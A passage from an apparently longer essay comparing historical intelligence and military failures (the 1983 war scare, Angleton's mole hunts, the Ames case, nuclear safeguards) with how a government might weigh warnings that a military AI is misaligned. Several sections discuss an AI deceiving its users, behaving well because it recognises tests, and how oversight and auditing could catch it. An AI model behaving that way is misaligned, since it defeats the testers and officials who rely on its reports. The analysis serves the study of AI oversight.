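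A hypothetical example shows how this can mislead a careful reader in Moscow. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, and each of ten independent signs is 1.5 times as likely before an attack as in normal times. Together the ten signs multiply the odds by about 58, which raises the probability to about 5.5%. But if officers would have sent the same ten reports anyway, because they were told to find signs, the reports are no evidence and the probability is still 0.1%. A reader who doesn't know why the officers are reporting will think an attack is about 55 times as likely as it is.

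Soviet leaders also relied on a computer. *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, in The National Interest, reports that the KGB ran a program called VRYAN, created in 1979 to assess the risk of an American first strike. The program weighted more than 40,000 pieces of data to identify unstable political situations. In a secret 1990 report, an advisory board to the American president concluded that the Soviets had been "highly dependent on a computer model" during the scare, as quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*.

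If the data included reports like those from London, the program could not have corrected them. It would have added up the errors of officers who were all following the same orders and produced a figure that looked more exact than any of their reports. If the American board was right, fear of an enemy led officials to rely on their own software, as the discounting thesis would predict.

In November 1983 NATO commanders rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Historians disagree about how close it came to causing a war. In its 1990 report, the American board wrote that the United States might have placed its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). The National Security Archive reports that the board believed Soviet leaders felt compelled to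 consider striking first at any sign of American preparations. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was seriously ill, so it was unclear who would make that decision.

Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that RYaN was nowhere near operational during the 1983 Able Archer exercise and that the Soviets and their allies watched the exercise calmly. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* notes that most of the East German and KGB files on RYaN cover the years from 1984 and don't discuss Able Archer, so they do little to settle the matter.

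Fischer's conclusion that the scare was "for real" is compatible with much of Miles's argument. Soviet leaders may have feared an attack for years without coming close to launching one that November. President Reagan asked in 1984 whether the Soviets were really afraid or only making propaganda, and the National Security Archive considers "both" the right answer. The unfinished warning system still reflects badly on Soviet judgement, because officials began collecting alarming reports before they had a reliable way to check them.

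### Poor sorting

In all three cases, governments facing an enemy gave warnings too much weight, which contradicts any general claim that such leaders ignore warnings. These cases would be less of a problem for the view that danger sharpens judgement if the leaders had only become more willing to act on unlikely threats. They would then have said that Iraq probably had no nuclear programme but that they couldn't take the chance.

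Powell argued at the United Nations that America couldn't run the risk posed by Iraq. But he and other officials also said they knew Iraq had weapons, and Rumsfeld said he knew where they were. So they had overestimated the probability that Iraq had weapons, and were also willing to act on a low one. Analysts who treat an innocent explanation as a cover story have a worse problem than a low threshold for alarm, because they read the same meaning into opposite evidence, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

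Haste can't explain these errors. American agencies argued about the aluminium tubes for about 18 months before their October estimate, and the belief in a missile gap lasted for years. A defender of Janis and Mann could reply that leaders become vigilant only when they see serious risks in every option, and Bush's officials expected the occupation of Iraq to be short and cheap. If so, danger improves leaders' judgement only when they also fear the consequences of their own plans.

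Another reason for caution is that the Cato Institute attributes American threat inflation to American safety, since a country that can survive its mistakes has little reason to check whether its fears are justified. A government under bombardment might check more carefully. The Soviet Union in 1983 is some evidence against that, because its leaders apparently thought their survival was at stake and still collected poor evidence.

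Like Pearl Harbor, these are famous failures, so they show that an enemy can make leaders worse at sorting warnings, but not how often this happens. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) notes that critics accused the Bush White House both of ignoring warnings before September 11 and of inflating the threat from Iraq. The same leaders could have done both within two years.

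### Alarm about a rival's AI

The inflated warnings were all about the enemy. In Iraq's case, officials at the same time neglected warnings about their own evidence, including the doubts about Curveball and the dissents on the tubes. A report that an informant is lying is much like a report that an AI is misaligned, because in both cases leaders are told that something they rely on is working against them.

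The incentives to raise alarm about an enemy differ from those to raise alarm about a government's own AI. Generals, arms makers and exiles may all gain from alarm about an enemy. If a government withdraws its AI, the supplier and the commanders who use it lose a great deal, while the benefit is spread across the whole country. The Cato Institute expects governments to do little about a danger when losses and benefits are distributed this way. However, a competing AI company would gain from alarm about the AI and might publicise or exaggerate the danger.

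Alarm about a rival's AI could also make leaders less willing to act on warnings about their own. In the earlier example of a war in which withdrawing the AI is damaging, F was 6, M was 14 and the threshold was 0.30. Leaders who put the probability of misalignment at 0.40 should therefore withdraw the system. But if exaggerated reports of the enemy's AI convince them that they can't fight without their own, they might raise F to 21. The threshold would then be 0.60, and they would keep the system. They would have weighed the testers' evidence correctly but made the wrong choice because they overestimated the danger of fighting without the AI.

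Companies have used a rival's progress to argue against restrictions. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind China. Inside government, Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 used similar reasoning when it ranked the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment". These examples show people using the argument, but not that it made anyone overlook evidence of misalignment.

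People disagree about whether Americans exaggerate China's AI capabilities. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) compared talk of an "AI gap" to earlier arms races and noted that America and its allies still led in chips, research and talent at the time. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) uses China to illustrate both the rewards and the risks of persuading people through fear.

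Others think Washington is not worried enough. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that President Trump's 2025 AI plan mentioned China only twice and ignored its political aims. Secrecy makes it hard to say who is right, as it did with Soviet missiles. A security specialist quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* points out that China has models it hasn't released, so its gap with the United States may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

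None of these writers measured whether officials who worry more about China pay less attention to faults in American systems. At least one institution has worried about both. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) called China's advanced AI a serious and growing threat, and in the same year the think tank published the working paper that criticised the Pentagon's casual attitude to misalignment. Unlike CNAS, however, a war cabinet might have to give up a weapon if it takes a warning seriously.

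## Mole hunts and the distrust of good sources

Forty years before the CIA wrongly trusted Curveball, some of its officers made the opposite mistake. They feared Soviet deception so much that they rejected nearly every Soviet who offered to help, and they searched for traitors among their own colleagues. James Angleton led this hunt. From 1954 to 1974 he ran the counterintelligence staff, which protected the agency from enemy spies.

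### Golitsyn's warning

Angleton had reasons to expect deception. As a young officer in wartime London, he learned that the British had found virtually all the German spies in Britain and were using many of them to mislead Germany. *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011) describes two communist operations that probably influenced him too. In the 1920s the Soviet secret police controlled the Trust, a supposed resistance movement that Western intelligence services secretly supported. Polish intelligence ran a similar operation from 1948 to 1952, deceiving the Americans and British, among others. Angleton had also been close to Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who turned out to be a Soviet agent and fled to Moscow in 1963.

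Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer, defected in Helsinki in December 1961. At first he told the Americans about one Soviet agent in the CIA, code-named Sasha, and said no agent there was as senior as the head of a country desk. By October 1964 he was telling John McCone, the CIA's director, that "there could well be 30". He had learned nothing from the KGB in the meantime. Royden found that, apart from Sasha, Golitsyn's leads came from reading CIA files and reasoning about how the KGB usually worked.

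Golitsyn also warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him and protect its agents. He thought the Soviet quarrel with China and even the Cuban missile crisis were staged. McCone, who had predicted the missiles, was probably unimpressed by that last claim.

### Nosenko's confinement

Another KGB officer, Yuriy Nosenko, approached the CIA in Geneva in June 1962 because he needed about $250 to replace missing money. He identified a Soviet spy in the British Admiralty, and the officers who met him cabled that he had proved he was genuine. One of them, Tennent Bagley, then read Golitsyn's reports at headquarters and within weeks was building a case that the KGB controlled Nosenko. Bagley later denied ever believing that Nosenko was genuine.

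Nosenko defected early in 1964, about two months after President Kennedy's assassination. He said that he had handled the KGB's file on the accused assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, who had once lived in the Soviet Union, and that the KGB had never recruited Oswald. The CIA had a strong reason to check his story, because if he was a plant, he might be covering up a Soviet role in the murder.

The CIA checked Nosenko's story badly. In April 1964 a polygraph examiner, who had heard in advance that Nosenko was a plant and that the test was meant to break his story, accused him of lying in every answer. CIA officers then locked him up. Within weeks, Americans found the hidden microphones he had told them about in their Moscow embassy, but his captors kept him in near-total isolation until October 1967. The agency's security office gave him a proper polygraph test the following summer and found no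 sign of deception. That autumn the office and the FBI both judged him genuine.

Nosenko had lied about his rank and some minor matters, so some of the inconsistencies his questioners found were real. Other apparent lies were translation errors.

### HONETOL and the rejected sources

Golitsyn gave McCone the names of five supposed Soviet agents on the CIA's payroll, all of whom had served in Berlin in the late 1950s. In November 1964 the CIA and the FBI began a joint inquiry called HONETOL, named after J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, and Anatoliy Golitsyn. The FBI lost confidence in Golitsyn and withdrew after three months, but the CIA continued alone and reviewed the files of scores of officers.

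By then the search for Sasha had already ended the career of an officer called Peter Karlow. Golitsyn recalled that Sasha's real name began with K and ended in "ski", and he picked Klibanski, Karlow's birth name, from a list of Slavic names. The FBI cleared Karlow in 1963, but the CIA pressed him to resign anyway. In 1964 investigators identified the real Sasha as Igor Orlov, a former CIA contract agent who had once used the name Kopatskiy.

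Orlov was the only real Soviet agent among the five. The career of another of the five, Richard Kovich, stalled although the FBI found no grounds even to investigate him. Congress eventually passed special acts to compensate Karlow and Kovich's family. Golitsyn also accused David Murphy, the head of the CIA's Soviet division, although Murphy himself had come to believe the theory and his division had declared at least twelve other Soviet sources false.

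Angleton rejected some of the West's best sources. Michal Goleniewski, a Polish officer, exposed Soviet spies in British and West German intelligence, but Angleton never accepted him. Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, supplied valuable information during the missile crisis before the Soviets executed him. Angleton believed in him at first but changed his mind after Golitsyn read Penkovskiy's file. Angleton also dismissed Dmitri Polyakov, another Soviet military intelligence officer, who went on to spy for the Americans for more than fifteen years.

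The hunt spread to allied countries. Canada's security service dismissed a senior officer, James Bennett, in 1972 without substantial evidence, according to Cram's *Of Moles and Molehunters* (1993). Norway jailed and then released Ingeborg Lygren, a secretary in military intelligence. CF2R's *In his defector he trusted* adds that the Norwegians arrested the real spy, another woman, in 1977.

### When confirmation counted against a source

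Intelligence officers normally trust a report more when an independent source confirms it. In 1964 Nosenko suggested that the CIA recruit two of his friends, Soviet officials in New York and Paris. Other sources had also indicated that both men might be willing. In a memorandum that July, the Soviet division described the other reports about one of them as "supporting our suspicion that he is being offered to us".

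John Hart, a retired officer whom the CIA brought back to review the Nosenko case, quoted this memorandum in an internal study in 1976 and wrote that the theory had "shattered the whole basis for confirmation". If a single authority in Moscow directed every source, no source was independent. Under the theory, anyone who vouched for Nosenko was also a plant, and Golitsyn, who said Nosenko was a plant, was the only honest defector.

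Some of this reasoning was sound. Suppose other sources confirm 80% of genuine defectors but only 20% of plants. Confirmation then multiplies the odds that a defector is genuine by four. If the KGB can arrange confirmation for its plants as often as genuine defectors receive it, confirmation doesn't change the odds, and officers should ignore it. But confirmation should count against a defector, as it did for Nosenko's friends, only if plants receive it more often than genuine defectors do, and nobody had evidence that they did.

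A better test was how much a source's information hurt the Soviet Union. The KGB might sacrifice one agent to make a plant believable, but it would hardly give up as many as Goleniewski exposed. But Angleton's group could explain even large losses by supposing that the KGB was protecting something more important, so no loss could be large enough to clear a source.

People who believed the theory also had no reason to stop at any particular suspect. Clare Petty, who worked on Angleton's staff, eventually concluded that Angleton himself was either a giant fraud or a KGB agent.

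### What the hunt cost, and the case for Angleton

Nearly all the CIA's best Soviet sources before 1970 had volunteered, so the agency did itself great harm by treating volunteers as enemies. Hart wrote in the CIA study that "nobody knows" how many more sources the agency might have gained by encouraging volunteers. He did not have time to examine most of the files, and he relied partly on the views of senior officers who thought the theory had set operations back by years.

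Time's *Stalking The Red Intruders*, citing a 1991 book by the journalist Tom Mangold, reports that the FBI gave Angleton a Soviet source's tips about spies around the world, and he put the tips in a safe. When his successor followed up the 20 leads, every one ended in arrests and convictions. According to Mangold, Angleton's neglect had in each case let the spies carry on for seven to ten years.

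In *The James Angleton Phenomenon* (2009), the CIA historian Robarge calls Mangold's book a "prosecution's brief", but also the most thoroughly researched study of Angleton. He warns that much of the Angleton story mixes fact with fiction. He doubts, for example, that Angleton ordered Nosenko's imprisonment or effectively shut down operations against the Soviet Union. The CIA ran Polyakov as a source in Asia from 1965 despite Angleton's objections, which supports Robarge's doubt about the shutdown. Royden quotes veterans saying that the mole hunt "paralyzed" operations, but drew mostly on critical studies like Hart's, so Royden's account and Hart's don't independently confirm each other.

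Robarge thinks Angleton was right to presume that the Soviets had penetrated the CIA, given how often they had penetrated other services. He thinks Angleton's caution was useful until the early 1960s, but that Angleton then relied far too much on Golitsyn and did more harm than good overall.

Angleton's defenders can also point out that Sasha is the only Soviet agent anyone has found in the CIA from his time. But Cram mentions two other moles from those years. One worked for Czech intelligence, which passed his material to the KGB, and the other worked for China. Angleton suspected the wrong colleagues, and Robarge also faults him for largely ignoring both services.

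Some of Angleton's allies never stopped believing that Nosenko was a plant. Bagley made that case in a 2007 book, which also argued that real moles had betrayed the CIA's spies. The Washington Times (2007) recommended the book but called an article by the CIA officer Richards Heuer the best published rebuttal apart from a book by Hart. The Cipher Brief's book review *The Spy Who Knew Too Much* also says that serious questions remain.

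In the CIA study, Hart made the strong argument against Bagley that there was no record of the Soviet Union ever infiltrating a major Western government with an acknowledged Soviet citizen, let alone a KGB officer. A plant who was never discovered would leave no record, but the Soviets had done very well by recruiting Westerners and had little need to risk sending one of their own.

### Moscow's doubts about its Cambridge spies

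Soviet intelligence had once made a similar mistake about Philby, one of five Cambridge graduates who spied for Moscow from inside the British government during the Second World War. In October 1943 Moscow told its London office that the five were really working for the British, according to *The Sword and the Shield* (1999), a history by Christopher Andrew and Vasili Mitrokhin based largely on KGB files.

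Soviet analysts could not believe that Britain would give secret jobs to men with communist pasts. They also found it suspicious that Philby, who worked for Britain's foreign intelligence service, and Anthony Blunt, who worked for its domestic one, never reported any British agents in the Soviet Union, though apparently there were none to report. The five had no British controllers, but Moscow sent eight men to London to catch them meeting some.

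Moscow's suspicion was as far-fetched as Angleton's, but unlike the CIA with Nosenko, Moscow kept collecting documents from the men it doubted. By June 1944 it had compared Philby's recent papers with material from other sources and found that they largely agreed. It took this as serious confirmation that he was honest and reconsidered its view of the whole group.

### One mole among 2,000 officers

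Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when moles are rare. In an invented example, an agency has 2,000 officers, and exactly one is a mole. A test catches 90% of moles and wrongly flags 5% of innocent people. It will flag about 100 of the 1,999 innocent officers, so the probability that a flagged officer is the mole is

0.9 / (0.9 + 99.95) ≈ 0.009,

or less than 1%. Somebody who knows only that the test catches 90% of moles might think a flagged colleague was almost certainly guilty, when the odds are about 111 to 1 against.

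A second test of the same quality would cut the innocent suspects to about five and raise the probability to about 14%. A third would raise it to about 74%. This works only if the tests' errors are unrelated. If every test treats service in Berlin as suspicious, they will keep flagging the same innocent people.

A flag can deserve attention despite the low probability, because a mole can get dozens of people killed. Under the threshold rule, even a 1% chance may justify a discreet look at an officer's bank records, but it can't justify what happened to Karlow.

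### Aldrich Ames

After the CIA forced Angleton to retire in 1974, opinion in the agency turned sharply against him. In the spring of 1985 Aldrich Ames, who worked on counterintelligence in the CIA's Soviet division, sold the KGB some information for $50,000. That June he gave it documents identifying more than ten of the CIA's and FBI's most important sources. He also helped confirm to the KGB that Polyakov, whom Angleton had called a KGB plant, was an American spy, and the Soviets executed Polyakov.

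By the end of 1986 the CIA knew that it had lost most of its Soviet sources, but the FBI did not arrest Ames until February 1994. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) explains much of the delay. A senior official reviewed the lost cases and found a separate explanation for each. The official treated a real pattern as a series of accidents, the opposite of Angleton's error of connecting unrelated events into one plot. A presidential advisory board had found that nobody in the Soviet division could "think the unthinkable" and suspect a colleague of being a spy.

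In November 1989 a colleague reported that Ames was living far beyond his means. Ames had paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of less than $70,000. The only investigator on the case soon left for a two-month training course, and nobody replaced him. He had recently spent a year investigating another employee's unexplained wealth, which turned out to come from a spouse's inheritance. Ames said that his money came from his wife's family, an explanation that probably sounded familiar to the investigator.

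Ames passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. Hart had written in the CIA study, a decade before the first test, that the agency's polygraph-based methods were "clearly obsolete." Former examiners later said Ames passed both tests because their colleagues had been too friendly to make him afraid of detection. Passing the second test made investigators less suspicious of him.

The hunt improved in 1991, when the CIA and FBI began working together. They listed the 198 employees who had known about the betrayed operations and chose 29 for closer attention. Starting from a list of 198 helps a great deal, because the hypothetical test would then flag only about ten innocent people, and a flagged person would have about an 8% chance of being the mole. The investigators then matched Ames's bank deposits to the dates of his meetings with a Soviet official, which was much stronger evidence than any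 polygraph result.

The CIA Inspector General thought the reaction against Angleton had played some part in protecting Ames. He wrote in 1994 that counterintelligence at the agency had "not recovered its legitimacy" since Angleton's excesses. But he also called the "Angleton Syndrome" a canard that people used to play down counterintelligence. He blamed a lack of resources and of attention from senior managers, while the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence blamed a culture that tolerated drunkenness and security violations.

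Ordinary neglect seems the larger cause. Ames began spying more than ten years after Angleton left, and nobody had to leave the case unattended for two months because of Angleton. Still, officers who remembered how false accusations had harmed Karlow and Kovich had an understandable reason to hesitate. This resembles the swing that Tetlock and Mellers describe.

### A suspected agent and a suspected AI

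A war cabinet with a suspect AI would be in much the same position as the CIA with Nosenko. The system supplies valuable intelligence but may be deceiving its users, who would lose a good source if they wrongly rejected it. Officials could also repeat the Soviet division's mistake by treating good behaviour as a sign of deception, on the grounds that a deceptive AI would try to behave well in tests. But unless misaligned systems behave well more often than sound ones, good behaviour is at worst uninformative.

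The base rate works differently for AI, though. Finding one mole among 2,000 officers isn't evidence against the other 1,999, but 2,000 copies of one AI model share the same training and therefore most of the same faults. Investigators therefore have to decide whether the model itself is misaligned, rather than find one bad copy. If they start with a probability of 0.20, as in the earlier examples, and the invented test flags the model, the probability rises to about 0.82. Even if they start at 0.01, it rises to about 0.15, far above the figure for a flagged officer. A flag on an AI may therefore deserve much more weight than a flag on a person.

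A false alarm about an AI model would also do more damage than one about an officer, because an army that withdraws a model loses every copy at once, while the CIA could lose Kovich and keep working. Leaders would be wrong to apply the main lesson of the mole hunts, that most suspects are innocent, to AI models, but they might still need strong evidence before acting.

An AI is easier to question than a defector. Testers can give it the same problem a thousand times, changing one detail each time, and start each trial with a copy that has no memory of the other trials. Nosenko's interrogators could question only one man, who remembered every session and became more exhausted as the questioning went on.

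Repetition helps less if every test has the same weakness. Starting from 0.20, one pass on the invented test lowers the probability of misalignment to about 0.026, and a second, independent pass lowers it to about 0.003. But if the model passed the first time because it recognised that it was being tested, it will probably recognise the second test too, and the probability will stay near 0.026 even after a thousand passes. Ames's second polygraph likewise added little because his examiners repeated their mistake from the first.

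Investigators caught Ames by checking records he did not control. A government could check an AI in a similar way by having people redo a sample of its wartime work, chosen afterwards so the AI could not know which cases they would check. The government should also be careful about using a second AI to judge the first. The CIA let Golitsyn judge other defectors for years without ever giving him the psychological tests it gave Nosenko.

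## Cautious military cultures and the control of dangerous weapons

Intelligence officers deal with people who may lie, while soldiers and sailors also work with machines that can kill them by accident, such as live bombs and jets landing on ships. Many soldiers and sailors distrust unreliable equipment. If their caution extended to AI, officers might press a war cabinet to act on the testers' report even while the enemy was attacking.

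### The military ethic

Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist, described this caution in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He thought the job itself gives professional officers a pessimistic outlook, which he called the military ethic. They expect people to be selfish and plans to go wrong. They want more weapons than politicians do but are reluctant to start wars, because they doubt the country is ready. They judge a rival by what it could do, since its intentions are hard to know and may change.

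That last habit would help with a suspect AI. An officer who had it would ask what the system could do if it acted against its users, and would not be much reassured by months of good behaviour. But Huntington also expected officers to overstate foreign threats out of caution, and an officer who overrates the enemy may be more reluctant to give up the AI.

Huntington derived the ethic from the nature of the profession rather than from surveys of officers, and real officers often depart from it. In October 1962 the Joint Chiefs urged Kennedy to attack Cuba, and Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, compared the blockade to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), Richard Betts found that American generals were generally no keener than civilian advisers to go to war, but wanted to use more force once a war had begun. If generals treated AI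 the same way, they would be more cautious about it before a war than during one.

Officers also want control over their weapons because they have to answer for the results. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorized his men to fire, but they fired at the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that it was his responsibility.

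Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that machines should not make such decisions in close combat, although he thinks an AI that flagged contradictions might have prevented his mistake. His story is odd evidence for human judgement, which failed in his case, but it helps explain why officers want to keep the decision. Keeping it would not protect them from a misaligned AI, because even a system that only advises, like the one Ramos would welcome, could mislead an officer about where the enemy was.

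### Aircraft carriers and near misses

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley asked why some organizations that run dangerous technology have so few accidents. Their answer became known as high-reliability theory. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described their main example in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), a study of American aircraft carriers. Crews land jets about a minute apart on a short deck crowded with fuel and bombs. Many of the sailors are barely twenty, and the crews turn over constantly.

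The researchers credited constant training, several people checking the same thing, and giving authority during flying to whoever is closest to the danger. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. In *Organizing for High Reliability* (1999), Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld retell the well-known story of a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. His superiors diverted the airborne aircraft to land bases until somebody found the tool, and the next day they held a ceremony to commend him. A tester with superiors like these would have little to fear from reporting a fault in an AI.

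The navy became this careful only after many crashes. According to the Naval Safety Center, American naval aviation lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and 39 in 1996. In between, the navy redesigned its decks, standardized how crews flew and maintained aircraft, and set up a safety centre to study accidents. Sailors' habits therefore developed alongside written rules, and the navy learned from frequent crashes which rules it needed. A misaligned AI that hid its aims might cause no small accidents to learn from.

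Scott Sagan challenged the theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared it with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that, however careful the staff, serious accidents will eventually happen in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees and in which one failure quickly leads to another. Sagan chose American nuclear weapons as a hard test of Perrow's theory because their handlers had plenty of money, discipline and backup equipment, but he still found a long list of near misses.

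Several false alarms happened during the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of October 25, 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence of a military site and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field, an air base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey mistakenly reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida because somebody had been running a tape of a simulated attack just as a satellite came over the horizon.

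In both cases, equipment meant to protect the country created the danger. Sagan also found that during the crisis, airmen at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had rigged their new Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them without the usual safeguards. They were afraid of the enemy and removed a control on their own weapon, much as the discounting thesis predicts.

Defenders of high-reliability theory can reply that none of these mistakes caused a nuclear explosion, and that people caught them in time. That is some evidence of skill, but luck can also produce a clean record. A country that runs a 7% risk of disaster every year still has about a 5% chance of avoiding one for forty years. Sagan also argued that officers learn too little from near misses because they play them down to protect themselves and their units. His cases make it hard to believe that military discipline alone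 would expose a fault in an AI, particularly if the fault embarrassed the unit that used it.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The builders of the first atomic bomb examined a warning that its explosion could make the nitrogen in the air fuse, and that the reaction could spread around the world. Edward Teller raised this possibility in July 1942, when J. Robert Oppenheimer met a small group of physicists at Berkeley to discuss how to design the bomb. Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who directed much of the research. Compton wrote in his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956) that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

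Hans Bethe, another physicist in the group, soon found mistakes in Teller's assumptions and concluded that the air could not catch fire. The best-known calculation is in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946, a year after the war. Fusing nitrogen releases energy, but hot air also loses energy as radiation. A reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it. The three physicists therefore calculated a safety factor:

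S = energy lost / energy gained.

The atmosphere is safe as long as S is above 1. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen fuses far more easily than they thought likely, and S still never fell below about 1.6. It fell that low only at around 100 billion degrees, which no bomb then planned could produce in a large enough volume of air. Hot air also loses energy in another way, which made the real margin wider. They still called for more work, because the argument was complicated and they had few experiments to support it.

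An often-quoted figure for the risk the physicists would accept comes from the novelist Pearl Buck. In 1959, after interviewing Compton, she reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been greater than about three in a million, and that the answer had come out slightly lower. Bethe later rejected this story and said the reaction was impossible. The surviving calculation also gives a safety factor, not a probability, so Compton or Buck may have supplied the number afterwards.

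If Compton did hold to a limit of three in a million, he was extremely cautious. Under the threshold rule, that limit implies that he considered destroying the world about 333,000 times as bad as giving up the bomb needlessly. About 2.3 billion people were then alive, so the expected deaths at that risk were about 7,000. Compton could easily have thought that a German atomic bomb would kill more people than that. His limit makes sense only if he thought the end of humanity was far worse than the deaths of everyone then living.

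Meeting a limit that low also requires great confidence in the calculation. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the physicists have made a serious mistake, and one in 100 that the air would ignite if they have. The risk is then ten in a million, more than three times Compton's limit. Able physicists did make such a mistake with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, which was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave.

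The Manhattan Project's check on whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere is the best wartime example in nuclear history of people taking a warning about their own weapon seriously while they feared an enemy. The check took fairly little effort, though, since a few physicists could do the sums while everyone else kept working. Those involved might have found the answer much harder to accept if it had shown that the bomb was too dangerous to build. An AI, unlike nitrogen, may also behave differently when it is being tested. And the caution came from scientists' habits rather than military ones, as no rule required Oppenheimer to travel to Michigan to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton.

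### Locks on nuclear weapons

By the late 1950s the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons, many without locks to prevent unauthorized use. In a 1958 study, Fred Iklé and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the air force, warned of accidental and unauthorized explosions and proposed combination locks among other remedies.

In late 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist from Los Alamos. They saw allied aircraft ready with American bombs. American law required the United States to keep custody of those bombs, but Agnew recalled that at one base custody consisted of a lone young sentry with a rifle. He took the problem to engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, who worked on a coded switch, known as a permissive action link, that kept a bomb from arming until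 somebody entered the right number. The committee sent its warning to Kennedy in February 1961, soon after he took office.

In June 1962, President Kennedy took the advice of his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. The locks solved a political problem as well as a technical one, because Kennedy could leave the weapons with the allies, who wanted them close at hand, without having to trust every sentry, pilot and future government in those countries.

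Many officers disliked the idea of putting coded locks on nuclear weapons. Leaders want these weapons always to work when ordered and never to work otherwise, which the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the "always/never" dilemma. Strategic Air Command, which ran America's long-range bombers and land-based missiles, worried most that a weapon would fail when ordered. A lock might jam, or a Soviet strike might kill the people who knew the code, and a bomber crew would then have risked their lives to deliver a weapon that couldn't detonate. The command trusted its screening and its rule that no one person could launch a weapon, and it kept the locks off its bombers for years.

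Strategic Air Command accepted coded locks for its Minuteman missiles but may have made them useless. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the command had set the codes to eight zeros until 1977, and that his checklist included making sure nobody had dialled anything else. The air force later denied that it had ever used such a code. If Blair is right, officers installed the safeguard as ordered but defeated its purpose, and civilian leaders didn't notice for more than a decade.

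Strategic Air Command was cautious in its own way when it treated the lock as one more part that might fail in battle. Commanders could likewise object that an off switch for AI might fail or that the enemy might find a way to use it. The U.S. government already has a similar fear about AI companies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum requires that no supplier be able to disable a fielded system without the government's approval.

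### Rules for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rules for weapons that choose their own targets are in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must make sure the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapon uses force, but the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

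Every weapon the directive covers must go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". Operators must have a clear way to switch the system off. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before full development and again before forces use them. Some types are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that shoot down missiles attacking a ship or base.

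A targeting adviser like the one in the testers' report would probably not need the senior review. The directive does not apply to systems that aren't weapons, and it exempts weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. An army could therefore comply fully with the directive while relying on a misaligned system to suggest those targets.

The directive lists possible causes of failure, including coding errors, jamming, decoys and enemy infiltration of the supply chain. The list doesn't mention an AI with aims of its own, but it is open-ended, and the required tests could in principle reveal such an AI. In urgent cases the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review, but not the testing rules. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records that Congress has passed a provision on notification of such waivers.

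Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September 2026, to update the directive, but no new text seems to have become public by early December. The memorandum also ordered yearly reviews of the directive, which had never had a fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Yearly reviews could help the rules keep up with AI, or give officials regular chances to loosen them. Michael Horowitz, who used to run the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, told the Council on Foreign Relations that an update made sense but that everything depended on its contents.

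Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine veteran, was more worried. In a June letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' control. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths, and said that foreign adversaries might deliberately cause such accidents in systems fielded too quickly. Gallego was using the enemy as a reason to be careful with American weapons. This argument might persuade a war cabinet, but it would also draw attention to tampering and away from faults that arose in the AI's training.

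### Faults that operators inherit

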